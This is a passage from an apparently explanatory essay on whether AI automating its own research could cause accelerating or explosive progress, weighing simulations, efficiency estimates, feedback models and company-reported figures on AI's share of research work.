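| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The simulations vary all the inputs within the ranges that published evidence allows. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

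Estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on model size. That factor equals growth of about 9% a year. If 9% were the right figure for an explosion without extra computing, efficiency returns would be only about 0.1.

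It may well be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to ever-larger models because their computing power was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds of algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to train larger models, so capability stops rising when computing power does.

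Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental computing, so the 49% doesn't account for the obstacle that Whitfill and Wu studied. The model also provides little evidence about the proportionality thesis, even though it treats capability separately, because it defines capability as the share of human tasks that AI can do, which can't exceed 100%. A system that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as more efficient.

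### Feedback through other industries

An explosion might not need to rely on software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that make one another more productive. For example, better software might speed up research on chips, and better chips might in turn speed up research on software.

Two fields whose growth would slow separately can accelerate together. Suppose that 1% better software raises the rate of improvement in software by 0.7% and in hardware by 0.4%, and that 1% better hardware raises the rate in hardware by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Each field's percentage growth would slow if the other stood still, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both are 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, so percentage growth accelerates.

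Davidson and colleagues add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

This result bears less directly on the thesis than the estimates of r do, because the design function D(x) holds a designer's budget and tools fixed, while the economic loop works by increasing them. In Cunningham and colleagues' account of the model, AI progress could accelerate even if algorithms never improved. More capable systems would earn more money, which would buy more computing for training, which would produce still more capable systems. Each generation would be more capable than the last even if it were no better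 at designing systems on a given budget.

### What one more point of capability brings

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is the closest to the thesis, because it starts and ends with the capabilities of AI models. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and try to estimate the three elasticities whose product must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

Two of the three figures in this calculation come from past data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are set at 1. Comparing models of different sizes suggests that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the index, or 6.5 points for each unit on a natural-logarithm scale. For progress to accelerate without outside help, each extra point must then raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus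 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues take the missing figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated, in early 2026, that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, studies of engineers had not conclusively found any benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. An average of 15% a point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. They conclude that present feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

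Multiplying the three figures gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so one point of extra capability supports about 0.6 of a further point at the existing pace. The difference form of the thesis requires a full point, so this looks like evidence against it for today's models. But the comparison is loose, because the 0.6 describes AI systems that assist human researchers, while the thesis is about the best system a designer could create. The 0.6 also reflects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which the design function leaves out by holding earlier knowledge fixed.

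The conclusion is also sensitive to its inputs. If the whole fourfold gain came from the most recent 8 of the 16 points, the gain per point over those 8 would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point's effect to be rising. They also cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. That would raise the returns to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated.

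Other corrections would make acceleration less likely. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would come to only about 4% per point. Labour is also only one input to research, so doubling each engineer's output will not double the laboratory's. In a note for METR, two of the nine researchers behind the calculation call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

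Returns that cross the threshold may later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own design where success is easy to check. Suppose a model needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing, the total falls by only about half, and the other process prevents further gains. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

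The acceleration could also be limited to the skills that AI research requires, as in Chalmers's correlation obstacle, while other abilities improve slowly for lack of data.

### What AI companies report

Companies now publish some figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each. Chan and colleagues report that the weighted share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

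This share measures how much of the work AI has automated, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, projects would finish at most 1.35 times as fast. Unless the engineers overestimated the gain, the fourfold speedup they estimated would therefore have to come mainly from AI helping with work that people still led. Outsiders cannot check whether AI has taken over the tasks that limit progress, because, as Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only the total shares, not the tasks or their ratings.

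Figures on code are more dramatic but no easier to interpret. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures how much better the resulting models are. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This is a larger input to research, so the measured returns will fall unless progress rises with it.

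Direct measurements of AI's contribution to its own improvement are rarer, and the contributions they find are sometimes modest. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose improvements shortened the training of language models by 1%. On well-defined optimisation problems, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

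AI capabilities as a whole have been rising faster, but feedback from AI into AI research can hardly have caused the early part of that acceleration. METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024, yet AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. Computing and staff were also growing rapidly, and Tadepalli attributes less than half of the growth in the horizon to better software.

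One of Anthropic's tests measures part of the work of designing AI by comparing a model's choice of the next step in a research project with the human researcher's. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 won 50% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The more capable model was better at choosing what to try next, as the thesis would suggest. But the win rates do not measure how much more capable these better choices would make the next model, which is what the thesis is about.
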